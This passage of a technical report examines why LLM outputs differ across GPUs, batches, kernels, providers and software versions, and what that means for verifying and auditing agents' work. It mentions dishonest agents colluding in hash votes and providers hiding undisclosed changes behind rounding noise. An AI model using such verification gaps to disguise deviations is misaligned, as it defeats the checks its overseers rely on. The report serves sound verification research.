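Compilers can change the rounding as well. A fused multiply-add multiplies two numbers and adds a third, but rounds only once, at the end. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and computes 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088. Rounding it to 5.61 before subtracting gives 0.01, while a fused operation gives 0.0088. Whether a GPU uses the fused operation can depend on how the compiler translated the program.

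How attention is computed has a larger effect. A simple implementation computes all the attention scores before turning them into weights. FlashAttention, a popular faster method, works through the text in blocks and rescales its running totals whenever it finds a higher score. Both compute the same formula, but they multiply, add and round at different points.

Splitting a model across GPUs changes the numbers only if it changes how a sum is computed. With tensor parallelism, several GPUs share each layer. If two GPUs each add half of the 4,096 products in a sum, the total may differ from the one a single GPU would get. The total can also depend on how the GPUs exchange partial sums. Gond and colleagues point out that in one common method, which passes partial sums around a ring, the order of addition depends on a token's position in the batch. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a different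 set of complete layers, so every sum stays on one GPU. Cankaya ran Mistral Small 3 this way on one, two and four A100s and got identical results.

### How much each cause matters

To measure the effect of the GPU itself, Cankaya ran the same 1,134-token prompt through Qwen2.5-7B ten times on each of seven GPU variants. Each variant produced exactly the same internal values in all ten runs. He then compared variants by the Euclidean distance between their values, where zero meant identical bits.

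Two versions of the A100 produced matching outputs, as did two versions of the H100 and the H200. An H200 could therefore have checked an H100's work on this prompt by exact comparison, although a rule requiring the same GPU model would have excluded it. But Nvidia's guarantee of identical results from cuBLAS covers only GPUs with the same number of processing units, and the H200 has more than the H100 PCIe card in the test, so the match might not hold for other AI models or prompts.

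Results differed even between GPUs of the same generation. Those from the A100 and A40, both Ampere GPUs, were 0.496 apart, almost as far as those from the A100 and H100, at 0.526. The greatest distance, 0.576, was between the A40 and the L40S. The L40S belongs to the same generation as the RTX 4000 Ada, whose output Chong and colleagues failed to verify on an A40.

Cankaya then tested whether a verifier with a different GPU could notice a change in the provider's settings. He divided the distance between the provider's and verifier's results by the usual distance between the two GPUs when their settings match. A ratio near 1 means that the change is lost in the ordinary hardware difference. These are the averages for comparisons between A100s and H100s:

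| Setting that differed | Ratio when reading a text | Ratio when generating |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weight format (AWQ or GPTQ) | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Attention implementation | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Batch size | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Number of GPUs sharing each layer | 0.90 | Not measured |

Based on these tests and others, Cankaya roughly ranks the factors that change the numbers. Number format and precision matter most, followed by the attention implementation and then the GPU model. Batch size, tensor parallelism and whether the model is reading or generating text matter less. The ranking comes from a few AI models on Nvidia GPUs, so it may not hold for AMD chips.

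Unlike the other causes, changing the weight format changes the weights themselves, so the results would differ even if the computer never rounded a sum. AWQ and GPTQ are both methods of quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, but each produces its own 4-bit approximation of the originals.

In the earlier example of rival countries, ratios this low mean that a verifier using an H100 to check an A100 probably could not detect unreported requests in a batch. The hardware difference would hide the requests' effect on the numbers.

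### Software that makes one machine repeatable

Several newer systems reduce the overhead of producing repeatable results or make those results more reliable. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built its own kernels for training and running its V4 models. According to Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS with its own matrix library and avoided split-K wherever it could. Where training would normally use atomic additions, the GPU's processing units keep separate totals and add them in a fixed order.

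*Vosti* describes two attention kernels that DeepSeek's V4 uses to generate text, one that uses a single processing unit for each sequence and one that uses several. Both add numbers in the same order, so the server can switch between them from batch to batch without changing a single bit of the output. According to DeepSeek's own measurements, its matrix multiplication is at least as fast as standard split-K in most important cases.

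These kernels control the order in which software combines results, which guarantees that a request's result doesn't depend on its batch and that repeated runs agree. They can't change how a tensor core rounds inside a single instruction, so they could still produce different bits on an A100 and an H100.

*LLM-42* keeps most of the fast kernels unchanged and corrects their results afterwards. The server generates a few dozen tokens in the normal way, with whatever batch size it has at the time, then replays them in one fixed-size pass. GPU kernels usually add numbers in the same order when the size is the same, so the replay gives a repeatable result. The server releases tokens to the customer only after this step.

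Suppose the server has generated three tokens, and the replay agrees on the first but gives a different second one. The server keeps the first, takes the second from the replay and discards the third, because it was generated from the old second token. It also replaces the internal values it had stored for these tokens with those from the replay, because even a small difference in them could change a later token.

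Most tokens agree, so the server had to recompute only about 11% of them in the heaviest test and less than 3% in most others. It does this extra work only for requests that need repeatable answers. When one of 11 simultaneous requests required a repeatable answer, *LLM-42* generated 911 tokens per second, compared with 931 when repeatability wasn't guaranteed. SGLang's deterministic mode slowed down all 11 requests and generated only 415.

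The provider uses the replay to check its own output, and a separate verifier would need to reproduce that replay. The method relies on the library adding numbers in the same order whenever the size is the same, which is a property of a particular library on a particular GPU. On another GPU, the library may choose a different order for that size. Agents A and B could run *LLM-42* on different hardware and each get repeatable answers, but A's answers could still differ from B's.

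*Vosti* aims for more than batch invariance. Its definition requires the same prompt and random seed to give bit-for-bit identical logits however the server schedules the work, even if the server changes the batch, reads a long prompt in pieces or reuses stored results from an earlier request.

Even with batch-invariant kernels, a model can compute different numbers when it generates a text than when it reads the same text in one pass. With Llama 3.1 8B and one choice of attention kernel, SGLang's deterministic mode passed all 296 tests in which only the batch changed. But when the researchers compared generating a text with reading it in one pass, only 3 of 384 pairs matched, because SGLang computed attention differently in the two cases. The second comparison is the relevant one for a verifier who wants to check an answer quickly by reading it.

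The low scores for Gemma 3 4B in the previous section had several causes, one of which was an attention kernel. In some layers, Gemma's attention covers only nearby tokens. The kernel used the length of the longest text in the batch to determine whether it needed to mask distant tokens, and the result also changed how it divided the work. One customer's long prompt could therefore change the rounding in another customer's answer.

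Vosti chooses its kernels and tile sizes when it starts and never changes them in response to traffic. Its developers used proof-checking software to show that the scheduling and memory management always give the kernels the right inputs. A second tool checks that each kernel performs the same operations in the same order for a given token, whatever else is in the batch. In tests on seven models, all 5,488 comparisons matched, including those between reading and generating.

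A verifier with the same setup could therefore process B's answer in one fast pass and expect exactly the logits that B computed while writing it. The proof covers a single GPU with a fixed model and software configuration, and *Vosti* explicitly does not guarantee the same result across compiler versions or hardware platforms. The proof compares two runs of the same compiled kernel and assumes that the GPU carries out each instruction the same way both times. This assumption fails between an A100 and an H100, because the A100 adds eight products before rounding and the H100 adds 16.

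## When do small numerical differences change what an agent does?

The same model can compute different values for every logit on an A100 and an H100 and still produce the same text. A rounding difference affects an agent's actions only if it changes which token the model picks, and that depends on how close the top candidates' logits were.

### How large a gap is safe?

Suppose the leading token has logit z₁ and the runner-up has z₂, and every logit on another machine is within e of its value on the first. In the worst case the leader drops by e while the runner-up rises by e, so the gap on the other machine is at least:

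(z₁ − e) − (z₂ + e) = (z₁ − z₂) − 2e

This is positive if the original gap was greater than 2e, in which case both machines pick the same token under greedy decoding. Lower-ranked tokens can't overtake the top token either, because their original scores were no higher than z₂.

In the refund example, `lookup_order` leads `escalate_case` by 2.5 − 1.35 = 1.15, so the choice stays the same as long as every logit moves by less than 0.575. If `escalate_case` had scored 2.45, the gap would be only 0.05, and the order would flip if `lookup_order` fell by 0.03 and `escalate_case` rose by 0.03. A gap below 2e doesn't guarantee a flip, since both logits may move in the same direction.

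Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) derive the same factor of two in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, but they apply it to measured changes in the gap, which already include the movement of both logits. The factor is unnecessary there, because the choice stays the same whenever the gap is larger than its change.

The condition also applies to sampling with the Gumbel-max trick. Both machines add the same seeded noise to their logits, so the gap between the two highest totals of logit plus noise has to exceed 2e.

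If the sampler instead picks a token by drawing a random number between 0 and 1, the token changes when rounding moves the boundary between two tokens' probability ranges past that number. The boundaries move most when no token is close to certain. At a temperature of 1, raising a token's logit by a small amount d changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)d, which is 0.25d when p is 0.5 but only 0.01d when p is 0.99. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern on three Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend 910. When the other prompts in a batch changed, probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 varied much less.

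Many samplers also discard unlikely tokens before drawing one. Nucleus sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a set total, such as 95%. As *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) points out, a tiny rounding difference can determine whether a token near that cutoff stays in the draw.

### How common are near-ties?

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, in 16-bit precision (float16) on the same texts, both alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions. The gap between the top two tokens' scores was below 0.05 at all 62, though only 4.3% of all positions had gaps that small.

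On an Nvidia L4 GPU, the top token changed at 320 positions in bfloat16, 45 in float16, and none in 32-bit arithmetic. Float16 keeps three more binary digits than bfloat16.

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* measured the gaps in three larger models at 2.6 million positions. The median gap was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, so small numerical differences would not change most choices. But about 1% of positions had a gap below 0.1, and changing the GPU typically moved the gap by about 0.06 in bfloat16.

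For these small gaps, the share of positions with a gap below a given size was roughly proportional to that size. Reducing the rounding error by a factor of ten therefore reduces the number of changed tokens by a factor of about ten, but some near-ties remain at any finite precision.

Rounding can even create an exact tie. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two bfloat16 runs that diverge at a choice between "know" and "have". In one run "know" led by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in the other "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The first pair of probabilities corresponds to a logit gap of 0.125, the distance between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers from 16 to 32. A single rounding step could therefore have turned a lead of nearly six percentage points into a tie.

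Training can make near-ties rarer. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty added a penalty for small gaps during fine-tuning, which reduced changed tokens by 35%. The share of answers that changed with the batch fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The remaining changes occurred at gaps as large as before.

### Why later text diverges

Hydari and Iqbal note that after one token changes, the rest of the sequence can diverge. The two machines then compute logits from different texts, so the logits can differ by far more than any rounding error.

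When a small numerical difference changes a word in the output, the change sometimes hardly matters, as when the earlier answers about Feynman split between "Queens, New York" and "New York City". But if the output is from an agent, the changed word could begin a different plan.

Long texts contain more chances for a near-tie to go the other way. If each token changes with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one change in L tokens is:

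1 − (1 − p)^L

If numerical differences have a p = 0.1% chance of changing each token, a 50-token tool call changes about 5% of the time. With 5,000 tokens of reasoning, at least one token changes over 99% of the time, even if the tool call at the end is also only 50 tokens long.

### The same model in twelve configurations

Yuan and colleagues tested how much small numerical differences can affect results. They ran four models of seven or eight billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems, using greedy decoding. Two were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Each model ran in 12 configurations, one for every combination of two GPU types (A100 and L40S), two GPU counts (two and four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). They repeated the tests in bfloat16, float16 and 32-bit arithmetic.

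Accuracy varied most for a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, in bfloat16. For this model, the paper reports standard deviations across the 12 configurations of 9,000 tokens in response length and up to 9% in accuracy, measured on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The length figure is an average over the problems, and responses were limited to 32,768 tokens.

With only 30 problems, each problem counts for 3.3 percentage points of accuracy. In the six A100 configurations, the model solved between 11 and 16 of them. Accuracy was much steadier on a set of 500 problems, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point.

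The texts varied more than the scores. On AIME, all 30 problems produced more than one text, with the first difference after an average of 46 tokens. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write long reasoning, also produced more than one text for all 30 problems, but its response length varied by only about 211 tokens and its accuracy by 1.7 points. In 32-bit arithmetic, all 12 configurations of the DeepSeek model gave the same text for every AIME problem.

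Rounding affected which problems the DeepSeek model solved in a single run, but had little effect on how many it solved on average. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each AIME problem in bfloat16, the model's average accuracy stayed between 54.2% and 55.2% in all six A100 configurations.

### GPU type, GPU count and batch size

The overall figures mix the possible effects of batch size, GPU count and GPU model. To separate them, Yuan and colleagues looked at how much the top token's probability varied before the texts diverged. The probabilities were generally steadier with larger batches. Using four GPUs instead of two usually increased the variation on L40S GPUs but often reduced it on A100s. Accuracy showed no clear pattern with any of the three factors.

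Probabilities also varied slightly more among the A100 runs than among the L40S runs when other settings changed. A verifier with different hardware needs to know how much probabilities differ between an A100 and an L40S, which this comparison doesn't measure.

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* gives a better-controlled test, because every run used one GPU and a batch size of 32. In bfloat16, the output text differed between at least two of the three GPU types for 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and benchmark. On a single GPU type, up to 25% of repeated runs differed because the requests fell into different batches.

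These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first counts a problem if any pair of GPUs disagreed in any of three rounds, while the second counts individual pairs of runs. However, changing the GPU type was enough by itself to change DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's output on the AIME problems. Its texts were identical whenever it ran again on the same GPU type, but they differed across GPU types for every problem.

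Batch size can also happen to have no effect at a particular text length. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that it changed none of the gaps in 512-token texts, but at batch sizes of 8 and 16 it changed more than half of those in 384-token texts. A provider that tested only the 512-token texts would wrongly conclude that its server was batch-invariant.

### LayerCast

Running everything in 32-bit arithmetic would remove most of these differences, but Yuan and colleagues estimate that it doubles both memory use and running time compared with bfloat16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in bfloat16 and converts them to 32 bits one layer at a time, just before each multiplication. This keeps all the arithmetic in 32 bits but uses 34% less memory than full 32-bit storage.

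In the tests, changing the number of GPUs or the batch size changed the output text for fewer than 3.4% of problems. The DeepSeek model solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems in each of the six A100 configurations, compared with 11 to 16 in bfloat16, depending on the configuration.

LayerCast saves memory but not much time. The speed of text generation depends largely on how fast the GPU can read the weights from memory, and the GPU still has to read the 32-bit copies.

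LayerCast also leaves some differences between GPU types. In the comparison of the A100, L40S and H100, texts changed in five of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, though never for more than 0.51% of problems. The gap between the top two tokens was identical to the last bit at only 2% to 4% of positions. LayerCast would therefore help a verifier that compares tokens, but one that compares hashes of the logits would still reject nearly everything.

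### AlphaFold 3 on different machines

A language model makes thousands of choices in sequence, so changing one can change later ones. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the structures of proteins and the molecules that bind to them, instead ends with one choice among finished structures. It generates five structures for each input and seed, scores its confidence in each and ranks them.

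Pazienza (2026), in *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction*, tested whether the top-ranked structure stays the same when the machine changes. He used the same inputs, weights, seeds and settings on two generations of Google TPU, three Nvidia GPUs and an Intel processor. The main tests used 60 proteins, each with a small molecule bound to it, and five seeds, giving 300 predictions on each accelerator. He registered the plan before the main runs.

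He also recompiled the program on the same machine, because a compiler may choose different kernels each time. A prediction counted as successful if the small molecule was within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of its measured position and the structure passed a set of validity checks.

| What changed | Predictions with a different top structure | Predictions that switched between success and failure |
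|---|---|---|
| Recompiled on the same TPU | 0% | 0% |
| Recompiled on the same L4 GPU | 7.3% | 1.7% |
| TPU v5e to TPU v6e | 18.0% | 3.7% |
| TPU v6e to L4 GPU | 20.7% | 3.3% |
| New seed on TPU v6e | Not comparable | 9.7% |

The top structure also changed in 20.7% of predictions between an A100 and an H100, and in 19.2% between the L4 and the Intel processor. The new structure usually put the small molecule in almost the same place, with a typical distance under 0.2 ångströms in the table's two comparisons across accelerators. A check that required the same top structure would therefore reject about a fifth of honest predictions, even though most of them remained just as successful.

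Near-ties again seem to be the main reason. The median gap between the top two confidence scores was 0.0012, and changing the accelerator typically moved a score by 0.0003 to 0.0006. Between the two TPUs, the top structure changed in 38.3% of predictions with the smallest gaps and 6.7% of those with the largest. Pazienza chose this analysis after seeing the main results, so it is weaker evidence than the rates in the table.

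Generating more candidates made disagreement more common. A TPU v5e and an L4 returned different top structures in 26.4% of cases with one seed and 48.3% with twenty, probably because more candidates had scores close to the best. An agent that drafts many plans and carries out the highest-scoring one could have the same problem, though the study didn't test language models.

Higher precision helped, as it did with LayerCast. Pazienza ran the main part of the network in 32-bit arithmetic and set matrix multiplications to their highest precision. Any two of the five accelerators then disagreed on at most 2% of top structures. The calculation took about 50% longer, and neither change worked by itself. A setting that made the L4 repeat its own results exactly did not bring those results closer to the TPU's.

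### Exact matching when honest machines disagree

A verifier that requires identical tokens will reject honest work if a small numerical difference changes the choice between two nearly tied tokens even once. Suppose two honest machines agree on 98% of tokens, the rate mentioned earlier, and that mismatches are independent. A 50-token segment then matches completely with probability 0.98^50, or about 0.36, so almost two in three checks give a false alarm. A 1,000-token answer has 20 such segments, and the chance that all of them match is less than two in a billion.

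The machines would have to agree far more often for exact matching to be practical:

| Tokens that match | A 50-token segment passes | All 20 segments pass |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 36% | 0.0000002% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 90% |
| 99.999% | 99.95% | 99% |

Mismatches may not be independent. A passage that the model could phrase in several ways might contain several near-ties, while a copied order number might contain none. If mismatches cluster like this, more segments will pass than the table suggests.

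The tests on the A100, L40S and H100 did not depend on this assumption. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the bfloat16 text differed between at least one pair of GPUs on about two thirds or more of the problems, so exact matching would often fail in these tests too.

### What happens in a group of agents

These measurements come from single models answering questions or predicting structures. None involved a group of agents that votes, audits its members or assigns blame, so applying the results to such groups is an inference.

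Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, includes runs in which a single model calls tools. The agent answered questions about the weather, mostly in Polish, using tools that always returned the same data. Three small models ran at six levels of quantisation, and some tasks gave a model the same prompt twice. At a temperature of zero, only 100 of 180 such pairs had identical outputs. Of the other 80, 43 differed from the first step. In some runs the model left out the wrapper that marks a tool call, and in others it reached the same tools by a different route.

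Prejzner considers this consistent with numerical differences on the GPU but did not isolate the cause. A later rerun of 80 task runs matched the originals exactly, even with a different driver and CUDA version. The study did not compare GPU types, so it can't show how often different hardware would change a tool call.

Some evaluations assume that small numerical differences never change what an agent does. *ToolFailBench* (2026), a test of tool use run on H100s and H200s, states that hardware differences affect only speed. That may be reasonable for those two GPUs, which gave identical bits in Cankaya's one-prompt test, but it would be risky for an A100 and an H100.

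Suppose A puts a refund case to a vote among five honest agents and accepts any answer whose hash at least three of them return. If three agents have H100s and two have A100s, the H100 answer may win only because more agents have that GPU. If all five have different machines, there may be no majority. But if three dishonest agents copy one false answer, their hashes will match, so a vote meant to protect A could favour colluders over honest agents.

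A could instead compare only the action, such as `lookup_order` and the order number, so that differences in wording don't matter. Short answers tend to agree more often. In tests that asked models to choose a number, *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* compared two software setups, one using bfloat16 and the other using float16. With greedy decoding, the two setups agreed in 117 of 125 cases.

Honest agents could still choose different actions if `lookup_order` and `escalate_case` had nearly equal scores. A could ask for every action close to the top score, but many cases might then have no single answer. Pazienza tried a similar rule with AlphaFold 3, treating the top two structures as tied if their scores were within 0.001. Disagreements between machines fell to between 3% and 6% of predictions, but about 54% of predictions ended in a tie.

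When an auditor replays a logged task on another GPU, the agent may choose a different token at the first near-tie and then call different tools. Teacher forcing avoids this, as long as the auditor supplies both the recorded text and the recorded tool replies. If the log also contains the top few logits, the auditor can check whether a mismatch happened at a near-tie.

The prompt has to be identical too. Llama 3.2's standard template inserts the current date. When tests comparing the A100, L40S and H100 ran over two days, the change of date alone made as many as 37.6% of problems appear to differ between GPUs. An auditor replaying last month's log would need to restore the original date before attributing a difference to the hardware or the provider.

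Rerunning a task can easily turn a failure into a success, or the reverse, even when no one cheats. The DeepSeek model solved anywhere from 11 to 16 of the same 30 problems on A100s when only the GPU count and batch size changed. So if B issues a wrong refund and a rerun on A's machine gives the right one, A might mistakenly conclude that B cheated.

To find the cause, an investigator can keep the machine fixed and change one thing at a time. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) ran all versions of each test item on the same device because its A100s agreed to the last bit but its A6000s gave different results. If B passed its work to a third agent, C, the investigator could replay C with B's original message and then with a corrected one. If C fails only with the original, B's message is the likely cause. If C sometimes fails with both, the investigator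 needs enough reruns to compare the two failure rates, because rounding alone could make a single pair of runs differ.

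## How do providers and software versions change the same model's output?

In the examples so far, both machines ran the model as instructed and differed only in their arithmetic. But agent B may buy access to an open model from one of many companies, and these companies run it differently. Two services that offer a model under the same name can therefore give different answers even if their chips round identically.

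### What a model's name leaves open

A provider goes through several steps between receiving a request and returning an action:

1. A chat template joins the messages and tool descriptions into one text, with markers showing where each turn begins.
2. A tokeniser cuts this text into tokens. If one version keeps "refund" whole and another splits it in two, the model receives different input.
3. An accelerator, such as a GPU or TPU, runs the model's weights, which the provider may have quantised.
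4. Sampling code applies the temperature and any cutoffs, then picks each token.
5. A tool-call parser looks for a tool call in the model's text and converts it into a command that other software can run.

Nvidia publishes several recipes for serving Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One runs Nvidia's 4-bit version of the weights, in the NVFP4 format, on four B200 GPUs. Another runs Moonshot's weights on eight H200s with different attention kernels. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* model card describes the original weights as 4-bit integers, so neither recipe is a secret downgrade. But in Cankaya's tests, changing the weight format changed the numbers more than 20 times as much as changing the GPU. A verifier using one recipe would probably reject work done honestly with the other.

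Operators also choose how to sample and parse the model's output. SGLang's *Kimi K2.6* instructions recommend a temperature of 1.0 when the model reasons before answering and 0.6 when it doesn't. The operator selects the tool-call parser when starting the server.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found 23 companies offering DeepSeek-V3/R1 through one Chinese routing service in late 2025. They argue that customers should identify a service by its provider and the time of measurement as well as by the model. They work for the routing service, which benefits when customers compare providers. Their evidence concerns price, speed and interfaces more than answer quality.

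*Token Arena* (2026) did compare quality across 19 services offering gpt-oss-120B. The best and worst AIME 2025 scores were 12.5 points apart, which the paper attributes to faster versions that use an 8-bit format. That may be right, but the gap is fewer than four of the 30 problems. In the tests described earlier, changing only the batch size and GPU count moved the DeepSeek model's score by five problems, so a gap of this size means little without many repeated runs.

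### Kimi K2 on other companies' servers

Moonshot AI acknowledges in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) that Kimi K2 performs inconsistently across the companies that serve it. Moonshot had published a test that sends the same prompts to a company's service and to Moonshot's own, then compares how the two use tools. Karvonen and colleagues cite results in which some companies' services were only 61% to 72% similar to the reference.

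They describe the measure only as "coarse statistics" about tool calls. The version documented in EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a page from an open-source evaluation tool, uses 2,000 prompts and treats Moonshot's decision to call a tool or not as the correct answer. It then calculates an F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of prompts on which both Moonshot's service and the other company's service call a tool. FP is the number on which only the other company's service does, and FN is the number on which only Moonshot's does. A second score measures whether the arguments of each call have the required format.

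The rough pass mark for F1 is 0.73. If a company's service calls tools as often as Moonshot's, it can reach that mark even when 27% of its calls are on prompts where Moonshot's service made none. Sampling probably causes some of that disagreement, because the two services don't share a seed. The test could reveal a badly broken service, but it couldn't show whether B ran the agreed computation for a particular refund.

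A low score doesn't prove that a company swapped the model. An engineer describes in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* how he ran Kimi K2's published weights on vLLM and sent about 4,000 test requests. Moonshot's service had produced 1,286 valid tool calls, while his produced 218. He traced the problem to three faults:

- vLLM left out a setting that the chat template needed, so the prompt ended without the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model often continued the conversation in plain text instead of calling a tool.
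- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the template pasted the list's computer code into the prompt.
- The parser expected every call to have an identifier such as `functions.search:2`. When the model wrote `search:2`, the parser discarded the whole call.

None of these faults involved rounding, and they would have occurred on any GPU.

After Moonshot corrected the template, the service made 1,325 calls, of which 1,007 were valid according to the article's table (the text gives 971). Its F1 score was 83.57%. The total was close to Moonshot's, but about 18% of its calls were on prompts where Moonshot's service made none, so comparing totals would have hidden much of the disagreement.

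Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the request didn't offer. Moonshot's service prevents these with a component called the Enforcer, which limits the tokens the model may choose. vLLM had no equivalent. A verifier therefore can't reproduce Moonshot's own output from the published weights and sampling settings alone. Where the Enforcer blocks the most likely token, an ordinary sampler would pick a different token from the one Moonshot's service picks.

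Moonshot has since released a broader test, described in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. The company developed it after complaints about low benchmark scores, many of which came from companies using the wrong sampling settings. The test checks those settings first, then covers image input, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. The announcement gives reference scores for Moonshot's own service, such as 98.4 on AIME 2025, and Moonshot promises a public leaderboard for other providers.

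A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. A company choosing a long-term supplier could do one, but agent A could not repeat it for every refund. A provider could also change its software the day after passing.

### Three faults at Anthropic

A company can have similar trouble with its own model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why some of Claude's answers got worse in August and September of that year. Anthropic serves Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, through its own service, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. According to Anthropic, the missing likely tokens and the stray Thai and Chinese characters came from two separate faults, and there was also a third. Karvonen and colleagues describe both symptoms as effects of one bug.

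| Fault | Where it occurred | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers configured for very long texts | Mostly Anthropic's own service, rarely Bedrock and Vertex AI | From 5 August; the fix reached the last platform by 18 September |
| Very unlikely tokens, such as Thai characters in English answers, got high probabilities | TPUs in Anthropic's own service | 25 August to 2 September |
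| The most likely token sometimes disappeared before sampling | TPUs in Anthropic's own service | Late August to 4 September for Haiku 3.5, and probably to 12 September for Opus 3 |

The disappearing token began with a rounding problem. The model computed probabilities in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, but XLA, the compiler for TPUs, converted some operations to 32 bits because they ran faster that way. Different parts of the program could then rank different tokens as the most likely. For example, 0.4505 and 0.4515 round to the same bfloat16 number, so a 16-bit operation treats them as equal while a 32-bit operation ranks the second higher.

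Anthropic had added a workaround for the precision problem in December 2024. In August 2025 it rewrote the sampling code to fix the problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. The TPUs used a faster, approximate method to find the most likely tokens, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Turning on debugging tools could make the bug appear or disappear. Anthropic switched to an exact method and moved some more operations to 32-bit precision.

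The misrouting fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If those requests had been spread randomly, 100 random checks would have had about a 55% chance of including an affected request. But a user whose request reached the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so one user might see repeated failures while another saw none. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the number of affected requests, which reached 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour.

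Using several kinds of hardware made the faults harder to find. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms and occurred at a different rate, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Anthropic's benchmarks didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

Comparing tokens between a TPU and a trusted implementation on another chip might have exposed the two sampling faults sooner. A verifier with different hardware therefore has an advantage in finding bugs over one with an identical machine, as long as it can tell bugs from ordinary rounding differences.

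### Software versions

A software upgrade can change the numbers a model computes even when the provider keeps the same weights and GPU. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* compared CUDA versions on A100s and found differences of 1% to 5% between 11.8 and 12.1, which accumulated from layer to layer. Versions 12.8 and 12.9 agreed in all 29 layers sampled.

Cankaya attributes the difference to the kernels that cuBLAS selected on the A100. The release notes for cuBLAS 12.0 describe new kernels for Hopper GPUs, changed settings for matrix multiplication and a bug fix for Ampere GPUs, the A100's generation. He concludes that these changes led the library to select different kernels on the A100 too, which added the same products in a different order. The notes for the later update list nothing new for the A100, so it kept the same kernels.

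The explanation fits the results, though it relies on release notes rather than a trace of the kernels in both versions. It implies that version numbers are a poor guide to how much the results will change. The update from 12.8 to 12.9 was harmless on an A100, but it might not be on a GPU for which Nvidia did add kernels.

Other software can have the same effect. PyTorch has changed how it divides sums among threads, and libraries for computing sines and cosines give slightly different results for some inputs. Many language models use sines and cosines to encode each token's position, so an update to a math library can slightly change the input to attention.

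Instructions for running a model often allow a range of software versions. For Kimi K2.6, Moonshot AI asks operators to use Transformers, a library that loads and runs models, at version 4.57.1 or later but below 5.0.0. Two operators could both follow this instruction and run different versions of it.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

Customers of an online service usually can't see its software versions. Providers sometimes offer dated snapshots, which are model names tied to a particular release, such as Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905. Customers who request one should at least not be moved to new weights without notice.

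A model's files can change even when the date in its name stays the same. When Moonshot corrected the template faults, it updated the files for Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 without changing the name. The vLLM project therefore tells users to download files from after a particular commit, a recorded change with its own identifying code. Two companies that both advertise "0905" could have different templates, depending on when they downloaded the model.

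The parser can change too. In the forum thread *Moonshotai/kimi-k2-instruct-0905 errors with tool calls*, the chip company Groq told customers that its parser had become better at detecting failed tool calls and that the service would now return an error so their software could try again. An agent that didn't follow the forum would have seen only that the same model had started to behave differently.

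*KBF* (2026), a method for recognising models from what they know, measured such changes between March and May 2026. One of 11 reference services, offering Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, drifted from its own earlier answers, with its mismatch rate rising from 1.7% to 7.8% (p = 0.023). In 11 tests, at least one result that extreme would occur by chance about 23% of the time. But the same shift appeared on the official service, so it was probably real and not caused by a reseller.

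A provider could make such changes visible by returning a configuration fingerprint with each answer, a short code that changes whenever the provider alters its serving setup. If B's fingerprint on Tuesday differs from Monday's, A can detect that the two answers may not be comparable. The code doesn't show what changed, and it works only if the provider updates it for every relevant change, including one to the parser.

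A dishonest provider can keep sending the old code. The provider also writes the model name in the response, so *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping such information as evidence without assuming it is true.

### Rounding, an undisclosed change or a bug

A mismatch between A and B can have three kinds of cause:

- **Rounding:** both sides follow the agreed specification, but their machines add or approximate numbers differently.
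- **An undisclosed change of specification:** B uses other weights, another number format or other settings than it promised.
- **A bug:** B intends to follow the specification, but its software does something else.

Which cause applies depends partly on what B promised. If the agreement specifies NVFP4 weights, running Moonshot's INT4 weights is an undisclosed change. If it only says "Kimi K2.6", B hasn't broken its promise, even though the logits are the same in both cases. Causes can also combine, as when a rounding difference inside Anthropic's software became a bug.

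Suppose B returns `escalate_case`, but A's rerun gives `lookup_order`. The same mismatch could have several causes. The two actions may have been nearly tied, and B's GPU rounded the other way. B may have used a smaller model to save money, or its template may have left out a marker. A faulty sampler may also have dropped the most likely token.

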